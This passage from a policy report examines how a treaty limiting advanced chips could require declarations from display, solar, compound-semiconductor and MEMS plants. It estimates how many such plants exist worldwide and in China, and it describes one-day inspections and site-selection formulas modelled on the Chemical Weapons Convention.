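| 7. Other tools for round silicon wafers | For lithography, etching, deposition, implantation and polishing: 0; 1–5; 6–20; over 20 | 1–5; 6–20; 6–20; 1–5; 1–5 |
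| 8. Power connection | Under 5; 5–20; 20–100; over 100 megawatts | Under 5 MW |
| 9. Changes since last year | "None", or the date and type of each reportable event | One used scanner bought in March |

Ranges protect commercial information, as they do on the chemical form, but this form asks for the exact number of the best scanners. A small hidden line might need only one or two, so a plant that had declared "1–5" could add a second without changing its declaration. For a compliant plant in these industries, the number should almost always be zero.

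Unused cleanroom space has its own entry because a violator could most easily put a line there. The power figure is of limited help in finding such a line. If a large fab draws 100 megawatts to process 50,000 wafers a month, a line for 1,400 wafers would proportionally need about 3 megawatts, and perhaps two or three times that because small lines are inefficient. An extra 5 megawatts would be obvious at the MEMS plant but very hard to notice at a large display plant.

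Coordinates let inspectors match a declaration to a satellite image. The OCPF form in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* has a space for latitude and longitude, but NACWC tells Indian companies they needn't fill it in. A postal address isn't enough for a treaty meant to detect extra buildings on a site.

Most plants would change little from year to year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which handles US companies' chemical declarations, provides a "No Changes" certification form for makers of ordinary organic chemicals. A chip treaty could allow the same, although it should require a complete form every few years so that companies don't keep certifying an old mistake. India's timetable is also worth copying. Companies there file by the end of January and the government reports to the OPCW by the end of March, which leaves two months to catch errors.

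### Totals instead of sites

A state could report only national totals for plants that are too useful to ignore but hardly worth a separate entry on an international list. These totals might include the number of LED plants, their combined cleanroom area and the number of silicon-wafer tools of each type.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states report national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals as well as declaring individual sites. *Declaration Forms and Activity Codes*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), lists separate forms for the two. Some countries have only totals to report. According to the OPCW, Bolivia, Bahrain and Panama filed national figures for Schedule 3 chemicals for 2024 without declaring any sites.

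Drafters could put a plant in the lighter tier if it has less than 10,000 square metres of cleanroom and no tools for silicon wafers of 200 millimetres or more. The invented LED maker would qualify, and the other three plants on the combined list would have to file the full form. Drafters could also include in the totals solar cell plants and MEMS plants without circuits, most of which fall outside the combined list, while solar module workshops would report nothing.

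Totals reveal less about any one company, which should make them easier for industry to accept. Other states could also compare them with trade records. If exporters had sold a country 2,000 etchers for silicon wafers and its declarations accounted for only 1,500, they should ask about the other 500.

Chemical trade figures rarely match that well. Most of the large transfers between the Convention's members show discrepancies, which China attributes largely to differences in how governments add up imports and exports, including shipments around the turn of the year. It says expert meetings at the OPCW reached the same conclusion. Chip tools are far fewer and have serial numbers, so their totals should be more accurate. But a small logic line might need only 20 etchers, so a 1% discrepancy in a total of 2,000 could be enough to equip one and still look like a clerical error.

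A total also doesn't tell inspectors which plants to visit if they doubt it. To solve this, the treaty could require companies in the lighter tier to send the same one-page form to their own government. The government would pass on only the totals, but it would have to release individual forms if the inspectorate found a discrepancy. It would also have to move a plant into the full tier as soon as the plant acquired a set of silicon-wafer tools. This arrangement depends on the government keeping honest records, which a violator might not do. Still, inspectors could compare the forms with one another and with the totals already reported, and a government that had to invent missing plants at short notice would find it hard to keep the records consistent.

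## How many plants would be covered, and how many are in China?

A treaty that made states declare every display, solar, compound-semiconductor and MEMS plant would cover roughly 1,150 to 2,130 plants, of which 450 to 1,090 would be in China. The ranges are wide because no free public count of plants by country seems to exist for any of the four industries. Market researchers usually publish annual production capacity and charge for their lists of individual plants.

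A country's share of capacity can be very different from its share of plants. China has 95% of the world's capacity for solar wafers, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) study reported by pv magazine Australia (2026). One plant in Inner Mongolia could supply all the solar demand of the European Union and India. The IEA puts the largest plants in each clean-energy industry at no more than 17% of global demand in 2024, which for solar would be about 100 gigawatts a year, measured by the peak power of the finished panels. Fifteen plants of that size would account for all of China's wafer capacity, but so would 150 plants a tenth as large, which would mean ten times as many declarations.

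### Displays

Counterpoint Research tracks 137 display fabs worldwide, 100 for LCD panels and 37 for OLED panels, whose pixels give off their own light. The figure includes planned fabs that have at least a 25% chance of going ahead. Counterpoint's published summary doesn't break down the total by country or by "generation", the industry's number for the size of the glass sheet.

The table below gives rough estimates based on the plants that panel makers have announced, adjusted to fit Counterpoint's total. The low figures leave out about 20 plants that may be unfinished or already closed.

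| Glass generation | Typical sheet (mm) | World | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 2,940 × 3,370 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 to 8.7 | 2,200 × 2,500 | 32–38 | 20–26 |
| 5.5 to 7.5 | 1,500 × 1,850 | 42–50 | 17–24 |
| 5 and smaller | 1,100 × 1,300 or less | 36–44 | 8–15 |
| Total | | 115–137 | 50–70 |

Only the first row is close to exact, but the Chinese total is plausible. An analyst quoted in Information Display's *China Continues to Expand Display Operations* expected China to have 28 display fabs by 2018, and Chinese companies have built many since. LEDinside's *OLED Industry Landscape Reshapes as Chinese Companies Ramp up Investment* reports three more under construction in late 2025, all for Generation 8.6 OLED panels.

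China has about half the display plants but a much larger share of the capacity. Counterpoint Research's *China's Share in Global Display Capacity to Reach 75% in 2028* puts that share at 68% in 2023. The shares differ because plants use different sizes of glass, and a Generation 10.5 sheet has about seven times the area of a Generation 5 sheet. Production is also moving to the larger sizes. TrendForce's *New 8.6-Gen Fabs Accelerate Capacity Shift, Putting Smaller LCD Lines Under Pressure* (2026) estimates that Generation 8.6 alone will make up about 26% of LCD capacity that year.

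### Solar

Before the cell and module stages of solar manufacturing, ingot and wafer plants melt silicon, grow it into crystals and saw the crystals into wafers.

Zhang (2026), in *光伏业“十五五”求变*, reports the China Photovoltaic Industry Association's capacity figures for each stage at the end of 2025. Dividing these capacities by an average plant size gives a number of plants, but the average is a guess. It must be far below the size of the largest plants. PV Tech's *Global solar PV manufacturing capacity could meet deployment needs in 2030* describes one such plant, a 38-gigawatt module plant in Taizhou. The table uses a different range for plants outside China because they are generally smaller.

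| Stage | Capacity in China (GW) | China's share | Average plant in China (GW) | Average plant elsewhere (GW) | Plants in China | Plants worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingots and wafers | 1,500 | 96.2% | 10–25 | 1–4 | 60–150 | 75–210 |
| Cells | 1,400 | 91.3% | 5–12 | 1–3 | 115–280 | 160–415 |
| Modules | 1,100 | 80.1% | 4–10 | 1–2 | 110–275 | 245–550 |
| Total | | | | | 285–705 | 480–1,175 |

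If China's 1,100 gigawatts of module capacity is 80.1% of the world total, about 273 gigawatts is elsewhere. At 1 to 2 gigawatts per plant, that is another 135 to 275 plants. China therefore has four-fifths of the world's module capacity but perhaps only half of its module plants.

Counts of companies are no more reliable. In an older article, *PV for sale or rent*, the trade publication PV Tech suspected that industry figures of 300 to 500 Chinese solar companies had been little more than guesses. The Chinese industry ministry's list of manufacturers that meet its standards might be a better check. Two Tongwei subsidiaries have separate entries, according to the company's *TW Solar's Chengdu and Meishan Companies Are Included in the List* (2025), so the list is closer to a list of plants than of corporate groups. It would still miss any plant that falls short of the standards, which could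 include the old and half-idle ones.

### Compound semiconductors and MEMS

The best figures for these two industries come from SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association. They count production lines as well as whole fabs, and none of the published summaries includes a number for China.

SEMI's *Power & Compound Fab Report* (2026) puts the number of fabs and lines in volume production in 2025 at 768, but many of them make power chips from ordinary silicon. A 2018 edition had about 890 entries, according to PowerPulse, with 530 related to compound semiconductors and 430 to power chips. About 70 must have been in both groups, presumably including makers of silicon-carbide power devices. Compound semiconductors therefore accounted for about 60% of the entries. If their share is now between 50% and 70%, the world has about 385 to 540 compound-semiconductor plants.

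China's share is harder to estimate. SEMI's *Power and Compound Fab Capacity Projected to Top Record 10 Million Wafers* forecast that China would have 33% of the combined capacity by 2023. Its share was probably higher in LEDs, where Semiconductor Today (2015) expected it to reach almost 40% of crystal-growth capacity in 2016. If China has 25% to 45% of the plants, it has 95 to 245 of them.

A separate count of LED, gallium and silicon-carbide fabs would be useful, because most LED makers rank low as hiding places. The only LED figure comes from an old SEMI database, which covered about 180 LED and optoelectronics fabs, half of which made LEDs.

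The MEMS figures also include plants that make image sensors for cameras. SEMI's *MEMS & Sensors Fab Report* (2026) lists 467 facilities and lines for 2018 to 2029, including research labs and plants that haven't opened. Evertiq's *MEMS and sensors fab capacity to grow 25% through 2023* (2019) reports SEMI's forecast that 46% of plants would make only MEMS, 40% only image sensors and 14% both. An earlier edition of SEMI's report classed 353 of 428 facilities (82%) as volume fabs.

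These percentages give a low of about 175 volume plants that make only MEMS, and a high of 280 if research lines and plants that make both products are included. SEMI expected China to rise from sixth to third place in combined capacity for MEMS and image sensors. If China has 10% to 25% of the MEMS plants, that would be 20 to 70 plants. This is the weakest of the estimates for China.

### The fabs a treaty would watch anyway

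No public count exists of fabs that can make logic chips at 28 nanometres or finer, the draft treaty's limit for advanced chips. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) tracks 424 fabs and lines for 300-millimetre wafers. That figure is an upper bound, since many of these make memory or older kinds of chip, and some are pilot lines.

Counting the sites of companies known to run such processes gives a much lower figure. TSMC has around ten, Samsung, Intel and SMIC have about five each, and UMC, GlobalFoundries, Hua Hong and a few others have one to three each. That makes about 40 sites, or perhaps as many as 70 with new plants and unannounced Chinese lines. Between 10 and 20 of them would be in China.

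### Totals under each trigger

An industry trigger would cover every plant counted so far. Estimating how many plants the other triggers would cover means guessing what share of each industry's plants would meet the building test (a large cleanroom with piped silane) and what share would meet the equipment test (a fine enough scanner or a full set of silicon-wafer tools).

| Industry | Share meeting the building test | Share meeting the equipment test |
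|---|---|---|
| Display | All | None |
| Solar cells | 0–5% | None |
| Solar wafers and modules | None | None |
| Compound semiconductors | 40–70% | 2–5% |
| MEMS | 40–70% | 25–50% |

Market researchers don't publish cleanroom areas, so the building shares rest on typical plant sizes.

The building and equipment triggers would also cover most ordinary fabs that make memory, power chips or circuits for cars, which makes the totals much larger.

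SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 chip facilities and lines of all kinds. Subtracting 150 future ones and the advanced logic fabs leaves about 1,400. If half to four-fifths meet the building test, 700 to 1,120 remain. Adding the display plants and a few solar plants brings the total to between 815 and 1,280.

SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) lists 227 high-volume fabs and 348 fabs and lines in all. For the equipment trigger, the low estimate adds the 227 to 60% of the 300-millimetre list, assuming the other 40% are planned, closed or incomplete. The high estimate adds the 348 to the full 300-millimetre list. Subtracting the advanced logic fabs leaves an estimated 410 to 730 plants.

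SEMI forecast that China would have 22% of the world's 200-millimetre capacity in 2023 and 25% of its 300-millimetre capacity in 2026. Partly on that basis, the table assumes that China has 20% to 30% of the plants under the equipment trigger and 20% to 35% of the chip plants under the building trigger, which covers more of China's compound-semiconductor industry.

| Trigger | All plants, world | All plants, China | Four industries only, world | Four industries only, China |
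|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1,155–2,130 | 450–1,090 | 1,155–2,130 | 450–1,090 |
| Building | 815–1,280 | 190–475 | 340–730 | 100–305 |
| Equipment | 410–730 | 80–220 | 55–165 | 5–50 |
| Building or equipment | 830–1,340 | 195–495 | 350–770 | 100–315 |

All of these figures probably overcount declarations, because a declaration covers a site, and many sites have several lines or make both solar cells and modules. The true number of declarations might be a quarter lower.

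The choice of trigger affects China more than other countries. China would have 40% to 50% of the covered plants under the industry trigger but 20% to 30% under the equipment trigger. Solar plants account for most of the difference. They make up nearly two-thirds of the Chinese plants in the four industries, and almost none of them would meet any trigger except the industry one.

Only a small part of the equipment trigger's total comes from the four industries. Most of it comes from silicon fabs that make older or simpler chips. A treaty that declared MEMS plants because of their tools could hardly leave those fabs out. (Some memory fabs among them would be under monitoring already, because the draft treaty covers high-bandwidth memory.)

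The lighter tier, which requires only national totals, would reduce the paperwork considerably. If 10% to 20% of compound-semiconductor plants exceed its limit of 10,000 square metres of cleanroom, there would be about 570 to 980 full forms worldwide, including 140 to 340 in China. The four industries would account for about 210 to 410 of these forms, including 70 to 170 in China.

Even those 210 to 410 plants are three to ten times as many as the 40 to 70 advanced logic sites. The industry trigger would cover at least sixteen times as many plants as there are advanced sites. But none of these lists is long by the standards of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose broadest class of plant has more than twice as many sites as the highest total in the table.

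### Closures and idle buildings

The number of solar plants could fall considerably over the next few years. *China 2025 Country Update*, from the IEA research programme IEA-PVPS, puts Chinese output in 2025 at 680 gigawatts of wafers, 660 of cells and 620 of modules. That is about 45%, 47% and 56% of year-end capacity. The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*.

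The Chinese government wants some of this capacity to close. Xinhua's *China to enhance regulation over PV manufacturing capacity in 2026* (2025) quotes an industry ministry official on plans to phase out outdated production. The government also ended a tax rebate on solar exports in April 2026, and an adviser to the industry association told Zhang that this might push smaller companies out of the market. But S&P Ratings (China)'s *光伏“反内卷”下的深度调整，谁能在寒冬活下来？* (2025) points out that most solar manufacturers are private, so official orders work less well than they did in steel and coal.

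If a third of China's solar plants closed, the industry total would fall by 95 to 235. The other totals would barely change. According to PV Tech, struggling Chinese solar companies have tended to go into hibernation rather than disappear, so closures may be hard to count. An inspectorate that used the industry trigger would need a rule for plants that have produced nothing for a year but still have their machines.

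Empty display plants matter more to inspectors than empty solar halls, and the recent display closures are mostly outside China. Counterpoint Research's 2025 list of Japanese closures consists of two Sharp plants at Sakai and two Japan Display plants, at Tottori and Mobara. In February 2026 Sharp said it would also stop production at its Generation 8 plant in Kameyama and look for a buyer, according to a TrendForce item carried by I-Connect007. Counterpoint expects Japan's remaining display fabs to run at only 33% of capacity by the end of 2026.

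More buildings will probably come onto the market. TechNode (2026) reports a scenario from the research firm Omdia in which the number of older LCD lines outside mainland China that can make car displays falls from seven to three by 2028. Their owners are closing, selling or converting factories because returns are low. Including the Taiwanese plants that chipmakers have bought or looked at, there may be 10 to 40 empty or partly empty display buildings worldwide. They would add little to any of the totals, but most would be in Japan and Taiwan. If Taiwan weren't a party to the treaty, drafters would need another arrangement for its buildings.

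### Chinese-owned plants abroad

The Chinese totals leave out plants that Chinese companies own in other countries. Most of the known ones make solar products in South-East Asia. In 2024 Vietnam made about 20 gigawatts of modules, Thailand 10 and Malaysia 7, according to pv magazine China (2025). If their plants averaged 1 to 3 gigawatts of capacity and ran at half of it, the three countries would have 25 to 75 module plants. Chinese companies own many of them, but there doesn't seem to be a published count. Sinovoltaics' *Southeast Asia Solar Supply Chain Map* (2025) lists the region's factories, so an inspectorate could count them and look up the owners.

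Wafer production has spread less. pv magazine USA (2025) reports that investors have put money into wafer plants in the same three countries to avoid American tariffs on Chinese goods, but volumes are still small. The IEA expects China's share of module supply to fall from 80% in 2024 to just over 70% in 2030, while India's rises from 4% to 10%. Because plants outside China tend to be smaller, this shift could increase the number of plants worldwide even if total capacity stayed the same.

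The host country would normally have to declare a foreign-owned plant. A Chinese company's factory in Vietnam would therefore be on Vietnam's list, or on no list if Vietnam hadn't joined the treaty. This hardly matters for solar plants, but it would matter more for a MEMS plant, whose owner could order silicon-wafer tools abroad and move them later. Declarations should name the parent company as well as the immediate owner, so that inspectors can see all of a group's declared plants together.

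### Building a better count

An inspectorate could cheaply narrow most of these ranges by buying SEMI's five current reports on 200-millimetre, 300-millimetre, power and compound, MEMS, and all chip fabs. Together they cost about $31,500 for a single user who isn't a SEMI member. The reports identify plants by company and product, so inspectors could compare them with what states declare.

However, the lists need constant updating. SEMI revised the entries for 163 of the 424 fabs and lines on its 300-millimetre list, and added 14 new ones, between early June 2026 and its third-quarter edition. Commercial researchers also have little reason to track a building after production stops, so an inspectorate would have to keep its own record of closed plants.

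## What could a one-day spot check establish without exposing trade secrets?

In one day, inspectors could probably confirm that a MEMS, solar or LED plant had no line for advanced logic chips. They could be much less certain at a very large display plant. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already make visits this short, and a chip inspectorate could copy most of their routine. But nobody has searched a display or MEMS plant for a hidden chip line, so estimates of what a search would find are based on reasoning about the equipment.

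### How a chemical inspection runs

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes each step of an inspection for British companies. The OPCW notifies the government, and officials telephone the company straight away. For OCPFs, the Convention's broadest class of plant, a team of usually two to four inspectors arrives at least five days later. At the airport, British officials check the team's equipment against an approved list. Two officials and an adviser from the government's defence laboratory then escort the inspectors throughout the visit.

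The company starts with a briefing, which can take up to three hours but usually takes one. It gives the inspectors a map and explains how it worked out its declared figures. The inspectors may then tour the site before proposing which areas to inspect and in what order.

The inspectors visit the declared plants and control rooms, and typically also ask to see disused plants, warehouses, workshops, laboratories and waste treatment. The guide lists what they want to know about, including corrosion-resistant reactors, air filters, vapour detectors, high-security fencing, the medicines in the first-aid room and the address of the nearest hospital. Many of these would be indirect signs that people on the site handle something very poisonous.

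The general rules in *Verification Annex Part II* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) let inspectors interview staff with a government representative present. If the inspectors want a photograph, someone from the plant or the government takes it. *Verification Annex Part IX* (same site) sets more restrictive rules for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The state must agree before inspectors can see records or any part of the site beyond the declared plants.

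In practice, British companies are expected to have information ready, including the previous year's records of production, purchases, deliveries, maintenance and waste. Inspectors use the production records to check the site's declared total, but they don't calculate a full balance of materials going in and out, which they do for scheduled chemicals.

If the inspectors ask for samples, site staff take them while the inspectors watch, and the samples are tested for scheduled chemicals. Inspectors need the state's agreement to send a sample from an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) to an outside laboratory.

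Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes up its preliminary findings. The company can point out errors and sensitive information in the draft, and British officials make sure that the inspectors' hard drives are wiped before they leave. The OPCW sorts any remaining problems into three categories:

- **Gather further information.** The declaration contains a small mistake, such as the wrong owner or number of plants, and the company corrects it next time.
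- **Issue requiring further attention.** The declaration has a serious error or omission, such as an undeclared plant, and the company usually has to correct and resubmit it.
- **Uncertainty.** The inspectors couldn't rule out a violation because records were missing or they didn't see enough of the site.

If the OPCW's Director-General can't clear up an uncertainty with the government, he informs the executive council. The general rules set no deadline for the government's answer.

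Inspections in Britain have gone smoothly. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) counts 93 inspections of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) since 2003. Three took place in 2025, one of them with sampling, and none left an unresolved issue. But Britain cooperates with inspectors, so its record is weak evidence about how the same routine would work in a country trying to deceive them.

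### Looking for a chip line

Most proposals for inspecting chip factories concern plants that openly make AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, suggests visits to find out how many chips a factory makes and what kind. At a display, solar, compound-semiconductor or MEMS plant, inspectors could check only whether any line could make advanced logic chips. They wouldn't need to know how much the plant produces, or for whom.

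The fastest check is to look for an immersion or EUV scanner, which a production line usually needs to make chips covered by the 28-nanometre limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The four industries don't need one for their ordinary products, so its absence would almost rule out such a line.

Some dry and immersion scanners look alike from the aisle, so inspectors would have to check the model number. They would also have to know about less common machines, such as one Canon sells that stamps fine patterns into the resist instead of projecting them.

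A state could keep the scanner in a neighbouring building, so inspectors should look for other signs too. The table lists the most useful ones, all inferred from how the plants work.

| Check | What an ordinary plant would show | What would raise a question | How a state might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list against the floor | Every tool for round silicon wafers is on the list | An undeclared tool, or an empty space with fresh pipe connections | False model plates |
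| Substrate | Glass sheets, square solar wafers or discs of the declared size | Sealed pods or loading ports for 300-millimetre wafers | Removing the pods before the visit |
| Lithography | Usually none in a solar plant, and coarse machines elsewhere | An immersion scanner, or chip-sized masks in a display plant | Putting the scanner in a closed room |
| Floor area | The rooms add up to the size of the building | A large space missing from the plan | Using a building next door |
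| Power, gas and waste | Cables and pipes end at declared tools | Heavy supplies running into a closed room | Supplying the room from another site |

Mask size is a good way to tell whether a display plant is making chips. A chip mask is about 15 centimetres square, while a mask for large display glass can be more than a metre long. Waste can also help, because chip lines polish their wafers with an abrasive slurry that display and solar cell makers hardly use. The operator of a display or solar plant would need to explain any tanks of it.

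Solar plants would be the easiest to check because a standard solar line has no lithography room. Inspectors could recognize such a room by its yellow lighting, used because blue light would expose the resist.

Inspectors should also be able to check a small MEMS plant in a day. The invented plant with 1,500 square metres of cleanroom declared at most 55 tools for silicon wafers. At two minutes each, inspectors could read every model plate in under two hours. The plant is too small for a complete second line, so they would mainly check that nobody had upgraded the existing circuit line with a better scanner.

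The hypothetical display plant, with 80,000 square metres of cleanroom, would be much harder to check in a day. A hidden chip line of 2,500 square metres would take up about 3% of that space. The inspectors couldn't examine every machine, but they could ignore any built for glass sheets several metres square and spend most of their time on closed rooms.

Suppose a plant has 40 closed rooms and a chip line is in one of them. If inspectors visit ten at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If only six rooms are large enough for a chip line, the inspectors could visit all six. They should therefore start with the building plans and measure a few walls to check that the plans are accurate. The size below which they skip a room would have to be well under 2,500 square metres, because a state could spread the line over several connected rooms.

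Total power use would be a poor guide at a display plant of this size, but the supply to a particular room could be revealing. A storeroom doesn't need several megawatts of electricity, toxic gases or acid-resistant exhaust ducts, so following the pipes and cables might be faster than asking to open every door.

Chemical inspectors normally inspect a site only during its working hours. Most display and chip plants run around the clock, so a larger team could work in shifts for the full 24 hours.

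Checking only whether a plant can make logic chips would miss packaging, and display plants might be more useful for packaging AI chips than for making logic. Inspectors there should also ask whether finished logic dies or memory stacks are arriving from elsewhere. They could look for machines that attach small chips to a panel, but this would be less conclusive than checking for a lithography scanner because some displays need similar machines.

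### What the plant could keep secret

Companies would worry most about their process recipes, the settings for each manufacturing step. These appear on screens all over a plant. Yields and customers' names would be sensitive too. Some compound-semiconductor plants make radar chips, or infrared detectors for night vision and missiles, so their governments would have secrets to protect as well.

American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes.

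Nuclear inspectors have worked close to secrets much more dangerous than trade secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads under New START. The host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count the shapes without learning the design. A MEMS company could similarly cover a machine's controls and leave its model plate and loading port visible.

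The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex Part X* contains the Convention's managed-access rules. Negotiators wrote them for challenge inspections, but they also apply to OCPF visits. The table adapts them to adjacent plants.

| Secret | Protection | What inspectors would still see | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Staff cover screens or log off | Model plate and loading port | Chemical rule |
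| Yields and output | The report gives ranges, not figures | Number and type of tools | Chemical practice |
| Customers | Staff cover labels and edit names out of records | Size and material of the wafers | Chemical rule, extended by reasoning |
| Plant layout | Inspectors follow an agreed route, and plans stay locked up on site | Every room large enough for a line | Chemical rule for the plans, reasoning for the route |
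| Defence products | One inspector looks in from the doorway | Whether the room contains a scanner | Chemical rule for exceptional cases |

A look from the doorway would be more useful in a chip plant than in a chemical plant, where an inspector can't tell from a distance what is inside a reactor. An advanced scanner with its resist-coating machine is at least as big as a van, so it would be easy to see. If a room is too secret even for that, the Convention requires the state to make every reasonable effort to show some other way that it isn't breaking the rules. The state can protect national security but can't use it as an excuse to hide a breach.

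Agreed routes are riskier, because a plant could design one that avoids a hidden line. The treaty could let inspectors leave the route at, say, five places that they choose during the visit, so the plant couldn't prepare those places in advance.

The UK government advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because inspectors will become suspicious if a plant routinely covers things. This advice would work badly in a display or MEMS plant, where nearly every machine has a screen showing sensitive information. A chip treaty should have a standard list of things any plant can cover without giving a reason. Inspectors would then need an explanation only for something unusual, such as a closed room.

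### Rules for the inspectors

Inspectors would remember some of what they saw even if their files were erased. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids its inspectors to record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to the treaty. They also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but these don't stop them from taking jobs in industry.

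A chip treaty might need to ban former inspectors from working for rivals of the companies they inspected, because a former inspector could be valuable to a rival display maker without handing over any documents. But a broad ban would make recruitment harder. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW already loses expertise because its staff can stay for only seven years.

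The pay gap would probably be smaller for chip inspectors, because they would need to know about manufacturing tools rather than AI models. Still, few mid-career engineers would accept a seven-year job followed by a long ban from their industry. A fairer rule would bar former inspectors for two or three years from working for competitors of the companies they had visited, and compensate them for lost income.

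Under the Convention's general rules, a state can reject an individual inspector without giving a reason, but it can't remove someone from a team once it has notice of a visit. With the same right under a chip treaty, China could keep out a former employee of a rival chipmaker. It could also reject the most experienced inspectors, so the inspectorate would need plenty of qualified staff.

### Missed lines and innocent plants

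Inspectors would be most likely to miss a hidden production line if the plant was large and the state had time to prepare. The state could build a false wall, present working tools as stored spares, or split production between several sites so that none had a complete line. If it split production, inspectors might notice half-finished wafers that the plant had no way of completing.

A reasonable guess is that a one-day visit would find a working line about nine times in ten at a small MEMS plant, but only about half the time at a very large display plant. Past inspections offer little help in estimating these rates, because most were at sites with nothing to find.

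Syria is an exception, and it suggests that even good access may not be enough. The head of the OPCW (2025) said there was no doubt that the former Syrian authorities had continuously tried to mislead inspectors about their chemical weapons programme. In November 2024, OPCW teams still had questions about two chemicals at the research centres where they had special access. These were the chemical detected in 2018 and a second one, with both civilian and military uses, that they had noticed in 2022 (OPCW, 2025).

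Chip inspectors would have one advantage over those teams, because a scanner is itself evidence of what a plant can do, whereas a chemical with civilian uses might have an innocent explanation. But if a government refused to open a room, chip inspectors would be just as unable to check what was inside.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including at chip factories, as possible now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The gaps between visits should matter less for chips than for chemicals, because a chip line would take many months to install and get working. A thorough visit that found nothing would be fairly reassuring for perhaps six months to a year.

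Innocent plants would sometimes look suspicious. Some display makers build tiny headset screens on 300-millimetre silicon wafers, and their plants would have the same sealed wafer pods as a chip fab. A MEMS company might own an old lithography scanner kept for parts. Experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention also suggests that many first declarations would contain small errors, so one etcher missing from a list would be weak evidence of a hidden production line.

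Because hidden lines are likely to be very rare, most plants that inspectors suspect would be innocent. Suppose one plant in 500 has a hidden line, and a visit detects it 80% of the time but also leaves serious questions about 2% of innocent plants. After 500 visits, inspectors would on average suspect 0.8 guilty plants and about ten innocent ones, so a suspected plant would have only about a 7% chance of hiding a line. The chance would be even lower if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that secret fabs are infeasible today.

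The 2% figure is an assumption. It may be too high, since the OPCW recorded no uncertainties in 2024, although operators of display and MEMS plants might want to keep more rooms closed.

A second visit that cleared nine in ten of the innocent plants and left the guilty one under suspicion would raise the chance that a suspected plant is guilty from 7% to about 44%. The inspectorate should therefore go back before it tells other governments about a problem. The British guide warns that a reported uncertainty suggests to every member state that the inspected country is breaking the rules, even if the real problem is missing records. A chip inspectorate should use separate categories for "we didn't see enough" and "we saw something that didn't fit".

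A violator could remove the evidence before a second visit, so the treaty should set a short deadline for that visit, perhaps two weeks. In the meantime, inspectors could put numbered seals on the doors and hatches big enough for a scanner, and staff could keep using the ordinary doors. Nuclear inspectors already use seals to detect undeclared movements of material. When the inspectors returned, they could ask about any broken seal.

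## Which plants should be visited, and how many visits would be enough?

With 20 visits a year in a large country, inspectors could make it risky to hide a chip line in the 50 or so plants best suited to it, but not in several hundred. A chip inspectorate would therefore have to visit some kinds of plant more often than others. The OPCW has faced the same problem for more than two decades, and a chip inspectorate could learn from its selection formula, partly from the mistakes in it.

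### How the OPCW scores a chemical plant

At first the OPCW chose sites to inspect in two steps. It drew a country, giving each the same chance, and then drew one of that country's "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), the Convention's broadest class. A country with one site was therefore as likely to be drawn as a country with a thousand. As Gulay and Forman explain, the OPCW has drawn sites in a single step since 2008, with odds that depend on both the country and the site.

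The current method comes from the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) and has applied since 2012. It starts with a relevance score, called A15, for each site:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

The table defines the factors and shows the score calculation for two invented sites. One makes pesticides in three plants, and the other makes methanol in bulk.

| Factor | What it measures | Values | Pesticide site | Methanol site |
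|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make discrete organic chemicals | The number of plants | 3 | 1 |
| M | Yearly output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for less or more | 3 | 1 |
| G | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7 | 7 | 1 |
| P | Any plant making chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 7 if yes, 1 if no | 7 | 1 |
| A | Time since the last visit | 1 if none in ten years; otherwise years since the visit ÷ 10 | 1 | 1 |
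| Score | | | 764 | 1 |

Because of the exponent, a site with four plants scores eight times as much as a similar site with one. The highest product value, 7, goes to medicines, pesticides and some complex organic compounds. The output factor rises and then falls as output grows, presumably because the largest sites tend to make one bulk chemical with equipment that can do little else. A recent visit lowers the score. If inspectors had visited the pesticide site two years earlier, it would score 153 instead of 764.

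Every factor comes from the short declaration that companies already file, except the date of the last visit, which the OPCW has in its own records. This was a condition of the reform, because member states wanted better targeting without supplying more information. As a result, the score includes no direct information about reactors, pipework or staff.

### From scores to a draw

The OPCW sorts sites into four pools rather than simply visiting the highest scorers. It divides each country's unvisited sites into thirds by score. The top thirds from all the countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

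The OPCW's Director-General decides each year what share of visits goes to pool D. Of the rest, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. For 2015, the OPCW planned 169 OCPF visits and set aside 34 for repeats, which left about 115 for pool A, 13 or 14 for pool B and 7 for pool C.

Within each pool, the odds depend partly on the country. A country gets points equal to

1 + ½ × √(number of its sites in the pool)

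so 4 sites earn 2 points, 100 sites earn 6 and 400 sites earn 11. A country with a hundred times as many sites as another gets only five and a half times as many points. The OPCW then repeats the calculation with the total of the country's relevance scores in place of the number of sites, and averages the country's share of the two sets of points. Inside the country, it divides the part that comes from the number of sites equally among them, and the part that comes from the scores in proportion to each site's score.

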